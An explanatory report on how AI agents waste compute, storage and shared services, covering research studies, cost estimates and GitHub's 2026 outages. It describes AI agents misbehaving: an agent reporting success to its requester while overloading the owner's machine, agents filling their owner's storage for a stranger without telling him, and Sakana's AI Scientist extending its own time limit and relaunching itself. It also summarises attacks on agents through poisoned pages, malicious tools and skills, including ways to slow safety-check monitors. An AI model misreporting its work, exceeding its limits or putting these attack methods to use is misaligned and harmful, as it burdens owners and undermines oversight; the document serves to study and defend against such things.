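The third attempt was a conversation in which Ash and Flux compared their recent projects. Flux saw its own messages labelled with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in the chat to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the exchange.

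On the fourth attempt, the researcher started a loop by telling both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange continued for at least nine days. In that time the agents designed, without being asked, a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues put the agents' consumption over the nine days at about 60,000 tokens, less than half the input of a ten-call run with 2,000-token tool results. The agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, but even if every token had been billed at Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, the total would have been $2.40.

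The bill may have been higher if the figure counts only the text of the messages. If the agents exchanged 200 messages of 300 tokens each, and the model reread the whole conversation for every reply, the input would total about 6 million tokens, or $48 at Fable 5.2's standard price. A five-minute cache would have helped little, because the messages would have been more than an hour apart on average. Even $48 over nine days is too little to set off an alarm for sudden spending, which explains how such a loop can last.

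The agents were better at recognising waste than at acting on it. Ash identified the problems with its scripts and with Flux but took no further action on either. It reported success on the monitoring task to the person who had requested it, while the load fell on the owner's machine. An owner relying on the agent for a warning would not have received one in either case.

The study shows that ordinary requests can have these effects, but not how often they do. The researchers were looking for failures, and only one of their four attempts led to an endless conversation. OpenClaw was also immature at the time, and several of its agents needed human help to finish setup.

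### Processes that outlive the run

Ash's scripts illustrate a problem that limits on model use don't address. Step limits and token budgets count only calls to the model, and a background script needs no further calls once the agent has started it. The host can therefore record a short, cheap and successful run while the script is still using the machine.

A process is orphaned when it keeps running after the program that started it has ended. On Linux, the operating system then assigns it to another parent process and lets it run. Ash's scripts were orphaned in a looser sense, because the host program was still running but no task needed them. A list of running processes shows a script's name and start time, but not which conversation led to it or whether anyone still wants the result.

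Scheduled jobs can last longer than background scripts, which normally end when the machine restarts, because a scheduler keeps its list of jobs on disk and resumes them afterwards. A job that calls a model each time it runs keeps using tokens indefinitely.

By default, OpenClaw sends the model a "heartbeat" prompt every 30 minutes, telling it to go through a checklist and see whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the host hides the reply from the owner. At 48 checks a day, an idle agent with a 10,000-token context uses 480,000 input tokens. That costs $3.84 a day at Fable 5.2's uncached price, or about $115 a month. The agents in the study probably used less, because their heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to start.

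A host can clean up by placing everything an agent starts in one control group, the Linux feature that also limits memory, and ending the whole group when the task is over. It shouldn't do this after every tool call, because an agent testing a website may start a web server with one command and need it for the next twenty. Some background work should also outlast the task, such as a backup the owner requested. The host should ideally require an end date for each exception, which is the safest arrangement because a forgotten job then expires without anyone having to find it.

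A limit also has to be set where the agent can't change it. An early example of the problem is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to generate research ideas, run experiments and write papers. Its developers recall in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that each experiment had a fixed time limit, set in code that the system could edit. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes extended the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

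In another run, the AI Scientist added a command to its experiment script that launched the script again. Each new copy did the same, so the number of processes kept growing. According to the original report, as quoted in the commentary *danger ai scientist danger*, a person eventually had to intervene. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, but the design error doesn't depend on the model. Any agent that can edit its own time limit may change it like any other line of code.

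### Storage stays full

Stopping a runaway agent frees the processor immediately, but the data it stored stays on disk until someone deletes it. The important quantity for storage is therefore the total since the last clean-up, whereas for processor time it is how much the agent uses at once. An agent that does nothing unusual but leaves behind 100 megabytes of logs and packages a day will fill a 20-gigabyte disk in 200 days.

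An overloaded processor slows every program down, but when a disk is full, programs that need to write to it start to fail, including ones unrelated to the agent. A database can't record transactions, a mail server can't accept messages, and the logs may stop at the moment the trouble began.

Shapira and colleagues tested storage with two other agents, Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked each to remember all their conversations. Both created a memory file for her, and the owner confirmed that the files grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes. The owner then reported that the email server was out of service. The agents hadn't told him about the growing files or the incoming mail.

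The memory files in this test show a problem more specific to agents than the email attachments do, since anyone can fill a small mailbox with large attachments, whether or not an agent reads the mail. Ten such attachments come to about 100 megabytes, or half a percent of an agent's 20-gigabyte disk, so the server probably ran into a smaller limit of its own. With the memory files, the agents responded to a stranger's casual request by committing permanently to storing data at their owner's expense, with no size limit or deletion date.

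### Saved state

Agents also fill storage even when no one asks them to remember anything, because many hosts save the agents' progress automatically. Khan's catalogue contains 13 entries, from five frameworks, on the growth of stored data. The documentation and user forum of LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain, show how saved progress can accumulate.

LangGraph saves checkpoints, which are records of the agent's current state, so that a run can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. According to LangChain's documentation, it saves one at every step. A simple sequence of two operations produces three checkpoints, one for the input and one after each operation. LangGraph also stores the output of each operation separately.

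When every checkpoint contains the full message history, storage grows the same way as input tokens. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 8 kilobytes of text, the text comes to 400 kilobytes, but the 50 checkpoints together take up about 10 megabytes, more than 25 times as much.

A developer described the effect in *Help Needed*, a post on LangChain's forum. The application had handled 16,000 conversations with 36,542 messages in total. Its database held 282,758 checkpoint records and took up about 30 gigabytes, or nearly eight records and roughly 800 kilobytes per message. The figures are consistent with each message setting off several steps and the software saving all of them, which is a simpler explanation than the exponential growth the developer described.

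LangChain's help page *Understanding Checkpointers, Databases, API Memory, and TTL* describes the result of letting saved data build up as "Storage cap reached, deployment inoperable." The agents then stop working for every user, including those whose conversations took up almost no space. A run can also fail while saving its progress if a single checkpoint becomes too large for the database to accept.

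The help page recommends keeping large items outside the checkpoints and setting a time after which old checkpoints expire. Owners can also delete most checkpoints by hand. According to a reply in *Checkpoint cleanup*, another thread on the forum, the newest checkpoint for each part of a conversation is enough to restore its current state. In the example above, keeping only those would reduce 10 megabytes to 400 kilobytes. The owner could then no longer return to an earlier step, for instance to find where a run went wrong or to restart it from just before the mistake.

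In a more extreme case, The AI Scientist changed its code during one run to save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model being trained, after every update. The files took up nearly a terabyte. If each copy is 100 megabytes, 10,000 updates fill a terabyte. Researchers usually save a copy only once every few hundred or thousand updates, because they need a recent one to recover from a crash and have little use for the rest.

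Automatic deletion is risky when an agent chooses what to delete, because a log file that looks useless may be the only record of a fault, and a large unfamiliar folder may belong to another user. Setting an expiry date when the data is created avoids this guesswork. A separate storage limit for each agent also helps, because an agent that reaches its limit can no longer write, but the mail server and the database on the same machine still can.

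## Attacks that make someone else's agent overspend

Someone who wants an agent to waste resources can enlarge the same quantities that grow by accident. Each kind of attack requires a different kind of access:

| What grows | What the attacker must control | What the victim sees | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per call | Text the model reads, or part of its training data | A slow answer, often a correct one | Whoever pays for the model or runs it |
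| The safety check before an action | Text in a page, file or message the agent reads | An agent that stalls between steps | The operator of the check and other agents that share it |
| Number of calls | A tool or an installed add-on | Extra steps before the answer | The agent's owner, and other users of the same hardware |
| Retained input | A tool the agent already uses | Large but plausible tool results | The agent's owner |
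| Memory and disk use | Ordinary access to the agent's chat | An agent that stops responding | The agent's operator and all its users |

### Longer output from a single call

A model takes more time and energy to generate a longer answer. The earliest attacks of this type, called sponge examples, date from 2021. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes them as inputs with deliberate flaws, such as spelling errors, that slow a model down and increase its energy use.

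Gao and colleagues first tried asking for very long answers. They sent 125 such requests to seven models, but average output stayed below 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. They traced this limit to fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to its job. A model rarely writes an answer longer than the longest one in its fine-tuning data.

They then spent less than $1 fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long answer. Afterwards, requests resembling that example produced 16,384 tokens, the most the model could write in one call, while a copy fine-tuned on ten clean examples averaged 489 tokens. The poisoned model did just as well as the clean one on ordinary questions, so a routine quality test would have missed the change.

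This attack requires slipping an example into someone else's training data or publishing a tampered model for others to download. *NaturalSloth*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, found that neither may be necessary, because ordinary-looking instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks can already cause excessive output. This finding may differ from the 2024 result because many newer models can write much longer answers.

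Attackers can also inflate a model's hidden reasoning. OverThink, an attack from 2025, places decoy problems in documents that a model retrieves. The model works on the decoys before answering the user's question correctly, and its owner pays for the extra reasoning. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retested OverThink on six models. Their tasks involved no retrieved documents, so they put the decoys in the user's request. Average output rose by a factor of 1.5 to 34, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

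In a ThinkTrap attack, a customer of the model service automatically searches for inputs that keep a model generating for a very long time, or without end. *ThinkTrap* reports that the method works on closed commercial models, whose internal workings the attacker can't inspect. In a conference presentation of the work, Li (2026) reports that the attack remained powerful under strict rate limits and could reduce a service's throughput almost to zero. With metered billing, the attacker pays for the tokens, and the harm falls on the provider and its other customers. If a company offers a free assistant, it pays for the tokens as well.

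An attacker can also slow down an agent over many calls with a single piece of text, because the text stays in the agent's context. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) first lured an agent to a web page they controlled, which then made it reason at length on that step and later ones. A shopping agent based on Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds per task instead of 30 and used almost ten times as many reasoning tokens. It completed 96% of its tasks correctly, compared with 95% without the attack.

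### Slowing the safety check

Many agents submit each planned action to a safety check. The checker is often a language model that reads the agent's context and decides whether to allow the action. The agent must wait for the decision, so anyone who can prolong the check can delay the agent.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that text in a web page, file or message can make a safety check's written reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length does, based on tests of eight models. Six earlier attacks, including OverThink and a partial reproduction of ThinkTrap, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%. The researchers' explanation is that a model asked only to judge safety pays little attention to unrelated problems.

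The tests also covered complete agent systems. In the worst case, one safety check in a group of cooperating agents took more than twelve minutes instead of about five seconds, a 148-fold delay. The average delay ranged from 1.6 to 10 times the normal duration, depending on how the text entered the system.

When several agents shared one checker, a single poisoned document also delayed agents that had never read it. They waited 113 to 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3%. In a software project, the poisoned text can remain in a shared file and slow down every later agent that reads it, including other developers' agents.

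The attack can succeed even when the checker returns the right verdict, because the delay has already happened. A time limit doesn't fully solve the problem, since the operator must then either allow unchecked actions or block legitimate ones.

### More calls through a malicious tool

Providers limit how much a model can write in one call, which limits how much an attack can cost the victim in a single call. *Beyond Max Tokens* describes a way around this limit. The attacker runs a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It offers the same functions as a harmless server and eventually returns the same result, but it first leads the agent through several calls that each require a lot of output. Six calls of up to 16,384 tokens allow about 98,000 output tokens.

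Zhou and colleagues tested this server with six models on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks. Average output under attack ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per request, or 65 to 658 times the output with the harmless tool. Mistral Large had the largest proportional increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, that raises the cost of a request's output from about a third of a cent to $2.29.

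The researchers ran the models on their own machine with eight graphics processors, so they could also measure the load. The attacks raised energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. At the peak, attacked sessions took up 35% to 74% of the memory reserved for text in progress, compared with less than 1% normally. Other work on the machine ran at about half its usual speed.

These tests used an emulator with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on full installations of OpenClaw, the program behind the agents that talked to each other for nine days. OpenClaw users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that often come from strangers. In the attack, a malicious skill made the agent go through a fake verification process before it released the requested data.

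Total input rose to between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of a normal request. The results for the strongest version of the attack were:

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Factor | Cost, normal | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

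The costs are upper bounds because they leave out cache discounts. For Gemini, the cache supplied 91% of the attacked input.

Output rose by a factor of only 2 to 16, far less than in the emulator. One reason is that these agents had a command line, which Gemini and DeepSeek used to run short scripts that produced the text the skill required, instead of generating it token by token. They still had to reread a growing context at every step. The factors are also smaller because a normal OpenClaw request is already large, since it includes the program's instructions, its tool descriptions and the text of every enabled skill.

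The attack disrupted the task in one case. In the strongest test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window, compacted the history and failed to return the expected result. That request would also have cost the owner more than any other in the table.

### Large results that stay in the context

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack in which a malicious tool returns large results that the model rereads on every later call. They tested six variants. Four mainly enlarge the retained input, one makes the model write more, and one sends the agent from tool to tool to increase the number of calls. Their main experiment covered 243 sessions with six model families, including harmless sessions for comparison.

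The simplest variant, which returned large results from the start, was the most expensive, averaging $1.43 per session. But it depended on the agent continuing to call the tool, and with Llama 3.3 70B, all nine sessions ended within two turns. A variant that began with small results kept the same model running longer and led to about 17 times as much input as the first call.

Across models and variants, sessions with more turns generally had more input relative to the first call. When the researchers compared harmless and malicious sessions that all made four tool calls, the malicious ones cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much. An attacker who can't prolong the session therefore gains little, at least in short runs like these.

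### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Most owners judge an agent by its result. If the agent finds the right product or fixes the bug, they have little reason to read through the steps it took. Automatic tests also usually check only the finished work, not its cost.

An attack can also continue longer if the agent still answers correctly. Li and colleagues required correct answers in OTora because a wrong action can make an agent stop early, which limits the waste. A failed task also gives the owner a reason to investigate.

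Many security monitors look for dangerous content, so they may miss these attacks. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, two safety classifiers and a self-check by the model each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked sessions. The long calls looked like a normal part of using the tool.

A high bill is also an ambiguous sign of an attack. In extreme cases, one harmless run of a coding task can cost 30 times as much as another run of the same task, so a run that costs five times the usual amount may not have been attacked. The owner can learn more from the bill by comparing many runs that used the same tool.

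How much else the owner notices depends on the interface. In one of the OpenClaw tests, Gemini made nine extra model calls and took 56 seconds longer than normal. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show such calls in full, while a terminal may replace them with brief progress messages. A scheduled job may show nothing while it runs, so the calls appear only in the logs and usage records.

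### Why the factors can't be ranked

Each study reports how many times consumption rose, but they measure different things against different baselines:

| Study | What it measures | Baseline | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Output of a poisoned model | Output after clean fine-tuning | 34 |
| Li and colleagues, *OTora* | Reasoning tokens per turn | The same agent without the attack | 11 |
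| Zhou and colleagues, *From Shield to Target* | Length of the reasoning in a safety check | A check of equally long harmless text | 63 |
| Zhou and colleagues, *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output per request | The same request with a harmless tool | 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | Total input | A normal request | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total input in a session | The first call of that session | 14,293 |

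The figure of 14,293 is especially easy to misread because it is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, so any long session gets a high score. The harmless fifty-call run in the earlier example of the input formula would score 540, which is 2.7 million tokens divided by 5,000. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the median score of harmless sessions ranged from 1 to 55, depending on the model, and one harmless session reached 209.

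The score also depends heavily on the size of the first call. The researchers started each session with a request of 2 to 10 tokens. A score of 14,293 means about 715,000 input tokens if the whole first call contains 50 tokens, and about 71 million if it contains 5,000.

Even within one study, a higher factor doesn't always mean higher consumption. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Seed-32B had the smallest factor, 65.5, but generated 85,037 tokens under attack, about 28,000 more than Mistral Large, which had the largest factor. This is because Seed-32B already generated more tokens without the attack. In the OpenClaw tests, Claude had the highest bill, though Gemini had the highest factor.

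Costs in dollars are easier to compare, although they depend on the price list. The most expensive attacked session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025, a ratio of 136. The medians were $0.715 and $0.014, a ratio of 51. The ratios are rough because the figures for harmless use come from only nine sessions.

A few dollars is a small loss for one session, but a malicious tool can affect every run that uses it. At the median costs, an agent that runs a thousand times a day would cost $715 a day instead of $14. The number of runs therefore matters as much to the owner as any factor in the table.

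### Filling memory and disks

*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, looks for attacks on the machine that runs the agent program. The attacker in the study only needs to send the agent messages through its web interface, as any user can, without a malicious tool or poisoned page.

The testing program AgentDoS first searches an agent's source code for places where the agent stores data. A language model then writes requests meant to reach those places and refines them according to how much memory or disk space they use. The program reports a flaw if the agent stops responding.

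The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. AutoGPT, one of the best-known early agents, had seven. By publication, 15 of the 36 had received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

An attacker's options depend on how long the agent keeps data. AgentDoS identified about 2,000 places in the code that could store too much. In 77% of them, the agent releases the data after one exchange, so a single request has to exhaust the machine. Another 14% keep the data until the chat ends, which lets an attacker accumulate it over several messages. The remaining 9% never release it, so small amounts from many separate chats add up.

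An agent's disk can fill up even when each request is limited. One agent allowed 30 seconds for a download, enough for about 300 megabytes, and also limited the number of messages per chat. But it never deleted the downloaded files, so about 34 downloads of that size, each within the limits, would fill a 10-gigabyte disk.

The operator may also blame the wrong person. If an attacker leaves a disk almost full, the next ordinary user's request may cause the failure.

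The true number of flaws may be much higher than 36. The researchers manually checked 103 places, a random 5% of those where AgentDoS had found nothing, and two were vulnerable. If the sample is representative, AgentDoS missed about 40 vulnerable places in the 20 agents. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two cases, but it casts doubt on the reported detection rate of 94.7%, which counts only those two as missed.

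### Stolen model credentials

Providers identify a paying account by a secret key, and an attacker who obtains the key can run models at the owner's expense without having to mislead an agent. The agent keeps working normally, so the first sign may be an unexplained charge or an exhausted allowance.

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described a case in which intruders stole cloud credentials through a vulnerable web application and used them to seek access to ten AI services. The intruders also appeared to be preparing to sell that access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day, about as much as 13,500 of the most expensive sessions that Zhang and colleagues recorded.

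Stealing a key has a clearer motive than wasting someone else's tokens, because the thief gets model use that is worth money. Some malicious tools could give attackers a similar reward. Zhang and colleagues cite LeechHijack, an attack in which a tool's results cause the agent to do unauthorised work alongside its own task, so the attacker benefits from the owner's spending without having the key.

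### How realistic the attacks are

AgentDoS provides the most direct evidence of weaknesses in existing software, because the flaws were in published programs that people already used. But the test conditions made those programs easier to bring down. Each agent ran on the minimum hardware listed in its documentation, or on 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if no minimum was listed. A larger server would take longer to fill, so an operator might notice in time.

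The other attacks depend more on access that an attacker may not have. In OTora, the lure worked in 89% to 95% of tests when the attacker could inspect the model's internals, but in only 39% to 58% when the attacker could only use the provider's interface. The two sets of tests used different models, which may explain part of the gap. The page also had to take effect once the agent reached it. For a shopping agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two stages succeeded 58% and 82% of the time at best, so the whole attack would work about 48% of the time.

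Malicious tools and skills have to get onto the victim's system first. Dong and colleagues installed the skill themselves, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the agent already used the attacker's tool. Their results show the cost once the tool or skill is in place, but not how often an owner would install one or how long it would go unnoticed.

Most of the tests also used models that are now old, and it is unclear whether newer ones would be safer. An agent that can write a script may avoid generating much of the output an attacker wants. But Zhou and colleagues found in *From Shield to Target* that models with stronger reasoning produced longer safety checks, because they followed the attacker's text more closely.

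A company that runs its own models has more reason to worry about slowdowns from these attacks, while one that rents them has more reason to worry about the bill. Luo and colleagues argue that attacks on the model itself are unlikely to make an agent unavailable to other users, because large providers isolate their customers from one another. The halved speed in *Beyond Max Tokens* occurred when attacked and harmless work shared one machine. ThinkTrap's throughput test also used a self-hosted model, according to Zhang and colleagues.

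The Sysdig case involved real intruders, but the studies of malicious tools and skills used the researchers' own accounts and machines and report no attack on an outside victim. The absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a victim who receives a correct answer and a slightly higher bill may never report anything. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns might not reveal such attacks either, because a session prolonged by a malicious tool could look like an ordinary retry loop.

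## Overload of shared platforms and model services

A shared service can become unavailable even when nobody attacks it and every client works as intended. Agents add to the demand on code-hosting platforms and model services, which can process only a limited number of requests at once. When a service is near that limit, a small increase in demand or a brief loss of capacity can take it from fast to unusable within minutes.

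### Why a busy service fails suddenly

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and some take longer to process than others. When several arrive close together, the later ones have to wait. A lightly loaded service soon has enough idle time to catch up, but a busy one has little, so each new cluster of requests joins a queue left over from the last.

The simplest mathematical model has one server that handles requests one at a time, with random gaps between arrivals and random processing times. The average time a request spends in the system, including the wait, is:

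Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here is the result for a server that can process 100 requests a second:

| Arrivals per second | Average time in the system | Average number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 1 |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 4 |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 80 to 95 requests a second adds 19% to the traffic and quadruples the average response time. A further rise to 99 multiplies that time by five. At 100 or above, the queue keeps growing as long as demand stays there. With 110 arrivals a second, 600 requests are waiting after one minute, and a new one waits six seconds.

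A platform with many servers stays fast until it is closer to full capacity, but then slows down more sharply. Bursts of requests make the delays worse than the formula predicts, and agents can easily cause bursts. For example, a host that starts a hundred sub-agents sends their first requests at almost the same moment.

Losing capacity has the same effect as gaining traffic. If the server in the table receives 80 requests a second and its capacity falls from 100 to 85, the average time rises from 50 to 200 milliseconds. Failures can also spread from one site to another. Suppose three data centres can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If one fails and its traffic moves to the other two, each receives 120 and becomes overloaded.

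### How retries add to the load

Most programs retry failed requests. If half of all attempts fail and a client retries up to three times, it sends every request once, half of them a second time, a quarter a third time and an eighth a fourth time, for an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts per request. This extra load is called retry amplification.

Retries work well when failures are unrelated to load. In this example, only one request in sixteen fails all four attempts, compared with one in two without retries. Agents benefit more than most programs because one run depends on many requests. If 1% of model calls fail at random, a run of fifty calls has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. With a single retry per call, the chance that at least one call fails twice drops to about 0.5%.

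When overload causes the failures, the same retries make the overload worse. At an average of 1.875 attempts per request, 80 requests a second become 150 attempts a second, 50% more than the server in the example can process. If every attempt fails, the 80 requests become 320 attempts.

Retries at different levels multiply. An agent's network library might try a request four times before it reports an error, and the model might then repeat the tool call twice, for twelve attempts in total.

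Overload can also outlast the event that started it. Suppose a short burst leaves 500 requests waiting at the example server, which is five seconds of work, and clients give up on each attempt after two seconds and resend the request. The server still processes the abandoned attempts in order, so it spends all its time on answers nobody is waiting for. After the burst, users again make 80 new requests a second, which the server handled easily before. But because every attempt now times out, those 80 requests become 320 attempts, and the queue keeps growing.

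This server can recover without extra capacity only if it receives fewer than 25 new requests a second, because 25 requests with four attempts each use all of its capacity. Operators therefore often have to turn away most of the traffic and let it back in slowly.

### GitHub's growth

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best-documented case of a shared platform under pressure from agents. Developers use it to store code and to review and test changes. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

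In April 2026, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote that the company had begun work in October 2025 on a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 had concluded it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. He attributed this mainly to a rapid change in how people build software, and wrote that the use of agents for development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

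He gave newer figures in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*:

| Activity per month | April 2026 | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 107% |
| Merged pull requests | 90 million | 130 million | 44% |
| New repositories | 20 million | 24 million | 20% |

If commits kept doubling every four months, they would reach thirty times their starting level in about 20 months, so the larger plan is more reasonable than it may seem. The number of commits per merged pull request also rose, from about 16 to 22. Agents that save their work often could produce this pattern, but so could other automation. The figures don't separate agents from people, so GitHub's explanation relies on its own view of its traffic, not on a published measurement of the agents' share.

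The company responded by adding more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. It filled its existing data centres with as much hardware as their power supply allowed and moved other work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure carried 12% of the platform's load in May and about 58% in August.

### Why one pull request loads many systems

Counting pull requests understates the work GitHub does to handle them. When an agent opens one, GitHub has to store the new code, check the agent's permissions and work out whether the change conflicts with others. It also updates the search index, notifies people who follow the project and sends webhooks, which are automatic messages to outside programs about the event.

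The pull request may also start jobs on GitHub Actions, the service that runs tests and other automatic tasks. Each job needs a runner, a machine that carries it out and reports the result. If a test fails, the agent may push a correction, which repeats much of this work. An agent that needs ten attempts to pass the tests can cause about ten rounds of work for a single merged change. GitHub's AI reviewer, part of its Copilot assistant, also runs on Actions, so automatic reviews add to the load.

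These systems depend on one another, so a small problem in one can become a large problem in the next. For example, if a cache answers 95% of requests, the database behind it handles the other 5%. If the cache's share falls to 90%, the database's load doubles even though users' behavior hasn't changed. Fedorov's April post lists this kind of effect, along with retries and growing queues, as reasons one slow component can disrupt several products.

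### 6 August: a routine update

In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) described how a routine update disrupted Actions for 10 hours and 42 minutes. The update was to an internal service that turns events, such as a new commit, into jobs. To install it, the system replaced running copies of the service, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites, which were already close to their limits, and overloaded them.

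The helper programs that carry network traffic for each copy of the service ran short of processor time and memory, and some restarted. Errors then spread to caches, internal address lookups and other services. Engineers reversed the update and found that the temporary loss of capacity had been enough to cause the failures, and that the update's contents were not at fault.

Over about two hours, engineers added capacity and slowed incoming work. A large backlog remained, and a hidden bug made it worse by assigning runners to jobs that were no longer valid. The runners kept trying to start these jobs instead of taking valid ones. Engineers had to fix this before the queues could drain, and some users had to restart their jobs by hand.

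International Business Times Australia's *GitHub Down Now?* reports that, at the peak, 71% of runs failed and 75% of the rest started more than five minutes late. Only about 7% of runs therefore worked without a delay of more than five minutes.

The affected service still ran in GitHub's own data centres. GitHub (2026) said in its July report that it had not prioritised moving the service to Azure, partly because the service could queue work when something went wrong. A queue protects against a short interruption, but the service must also handle the accumulated work when it recovers.

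### 17 August: a retry storm

Eleven days later, traffic reached a new peak in the Central US data centre. A helper program reached its limit on simultaneous requests, and the system didn't start more copies because its scaling rule monitored only the main service. Four load balancers, the machines that distribute traffic among servers, then ran out of network capacity. They also carried login traffic, so the failure affected many products at once.

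Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), a copy of GitHub's status report, gives the timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors and delays begin |
| 14:04 | GitHub reports errors in about 20% of web and programming-interface requests, and about 50% of some downloads |
| 16:36 | Most services recover |
| 18:03 | Actions recovers |
| 19:13 | GitHub reports an improvement after partly switching off login retries |
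| 21:02 | Copilot's login service recovers fully |

Engineers had moved some of the traffic to Northern Virginia. Slow replies from one internal service then triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that made the editor repeatedly request login credentials for Copilot. Requests to Copilot's login service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. If clients retried each request at most three times, traffic could rise at most fourfold, so the roughly tenfold rise fits GitHub's account that some clients had entered a retry loop.

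The overloaded load balancers recovered quickly once engineers paused all four at the same time. Copilot's login service took almost four and a half hours longer to recover than most other services, because extra requests kept it overloaded after the original shortage in Central US had ended, much as in the example of the 500 waiting requests. Engineers reduced the retries, blocked new login requests and then readmitted them gradually.

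GitHub's explanations of the outage seem inconsistent. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* emphasises the faulty scaling rule, while Fedorov wrote that neither August outage came from a code or configuration change. Both can be true if the rule was already wrong before that day but did no visible harm until traffic reached the new peak. The outage would then have required both the growth in traffic and the configuration error.

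### 26 August: a database at its limit

The third incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database shared by several parts of Actions was already close to its limit. Queries slowed until the database could no longer keep up, and the service that assigns jobs to runners fell behind.

Engineers switched to a standby copy of the database, but this helped only briefly, probably because the standby faced the same demand. They then limited the flow of incoming events, but their first limit was too high to protect the database. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker, a control that cuts traffic when a system shows signs of strain, so engineers had to adjust the limits by hand and raise them in small steps.

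In its report on this incident, GitHub said its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the monthly growth of Actions. Fedorov wrote that month that completed Actions runs had risen from between 15 and 30 million early in the year to about 115 million.

### What GitHub attributes to agents

GitHub attributes the growth in demand mainly to agents, but it doesn't blame them for the individual outages. In the three August incidents, growth had used up the spare capacity, and then an ordinary event, such as an update or a daily peak, triggered a failure. The claim that the growth came mainly from agents depends on GitHub's judgement. Its account of how the outages happened is better supported, because the company published the technical sequence of each incident.

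GitHub also has an interest in how people see these outages, because it sells coding agents, which produce some of the load, and because rapid growth is a more flattering explanation than poor planning. But Fedorov accepted responsibility, writing that growth "does not excuse these outages".

Many other incidents had little visible connection with demand. The July report covers eight:

| Date in July | What went wrong |
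|---|---|
| 8 | An automatic process changed a setting on running machines |
| 9 | Part of a data service for the busiest group of runners became overloaded |
| 16 | An outside search provider failed |
| 19 | Incomplete data led to a faulty change in internal address lookups |
| 19–20 | A security certificate expired |
| 21 | An infrastructure change broke some automated logins |
| 24 | A cancelled database operation removed a table that was still in use |
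| 25 | Maintenance and a capacity change interfered with each other |

Only the 9 July incident clearly began with an overloaded component. Similar mistakes occurred in other months. GitHub (2026) reported that repairs after an outage on 5 May introduced the configuration error that caused another outage the next day. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests and Issues* (2026) traces errors on 12 August to a database instruction that referred to an index the company had recently removed.

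Growth may still have contributed indirectly to some of these failures, because a company that needs more capacity has to change its systems while people are using them. On 25 July, engineers sent traffic back to a region where they were still adding capacity. Several of its machines failed, and at the peak 60% of Actions runs ended with an infrastructure error. The expired certificate was presumably unrelated to growth.

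Agents also appear to have played no part in the failure of GitHub's search system on 27 April. In the April post, Fedorov wrote that the likely cause was a botnet attack, in which someone floods a service with traffic from many hijacked computers.

### From September on

On 1 September, a surge of new commits overloaded GitHub's machines that update pull requests. GitHub (2026) reported on its status page that the typical time to refresh a comparison of old and new code rose from about 3 seconds to over 2 minutes. More than 140,000 customer accounts had at least one delayed refresh during the worst 75 minutes. Automatic scaling failed again, so engineers had to add capacity by hand.

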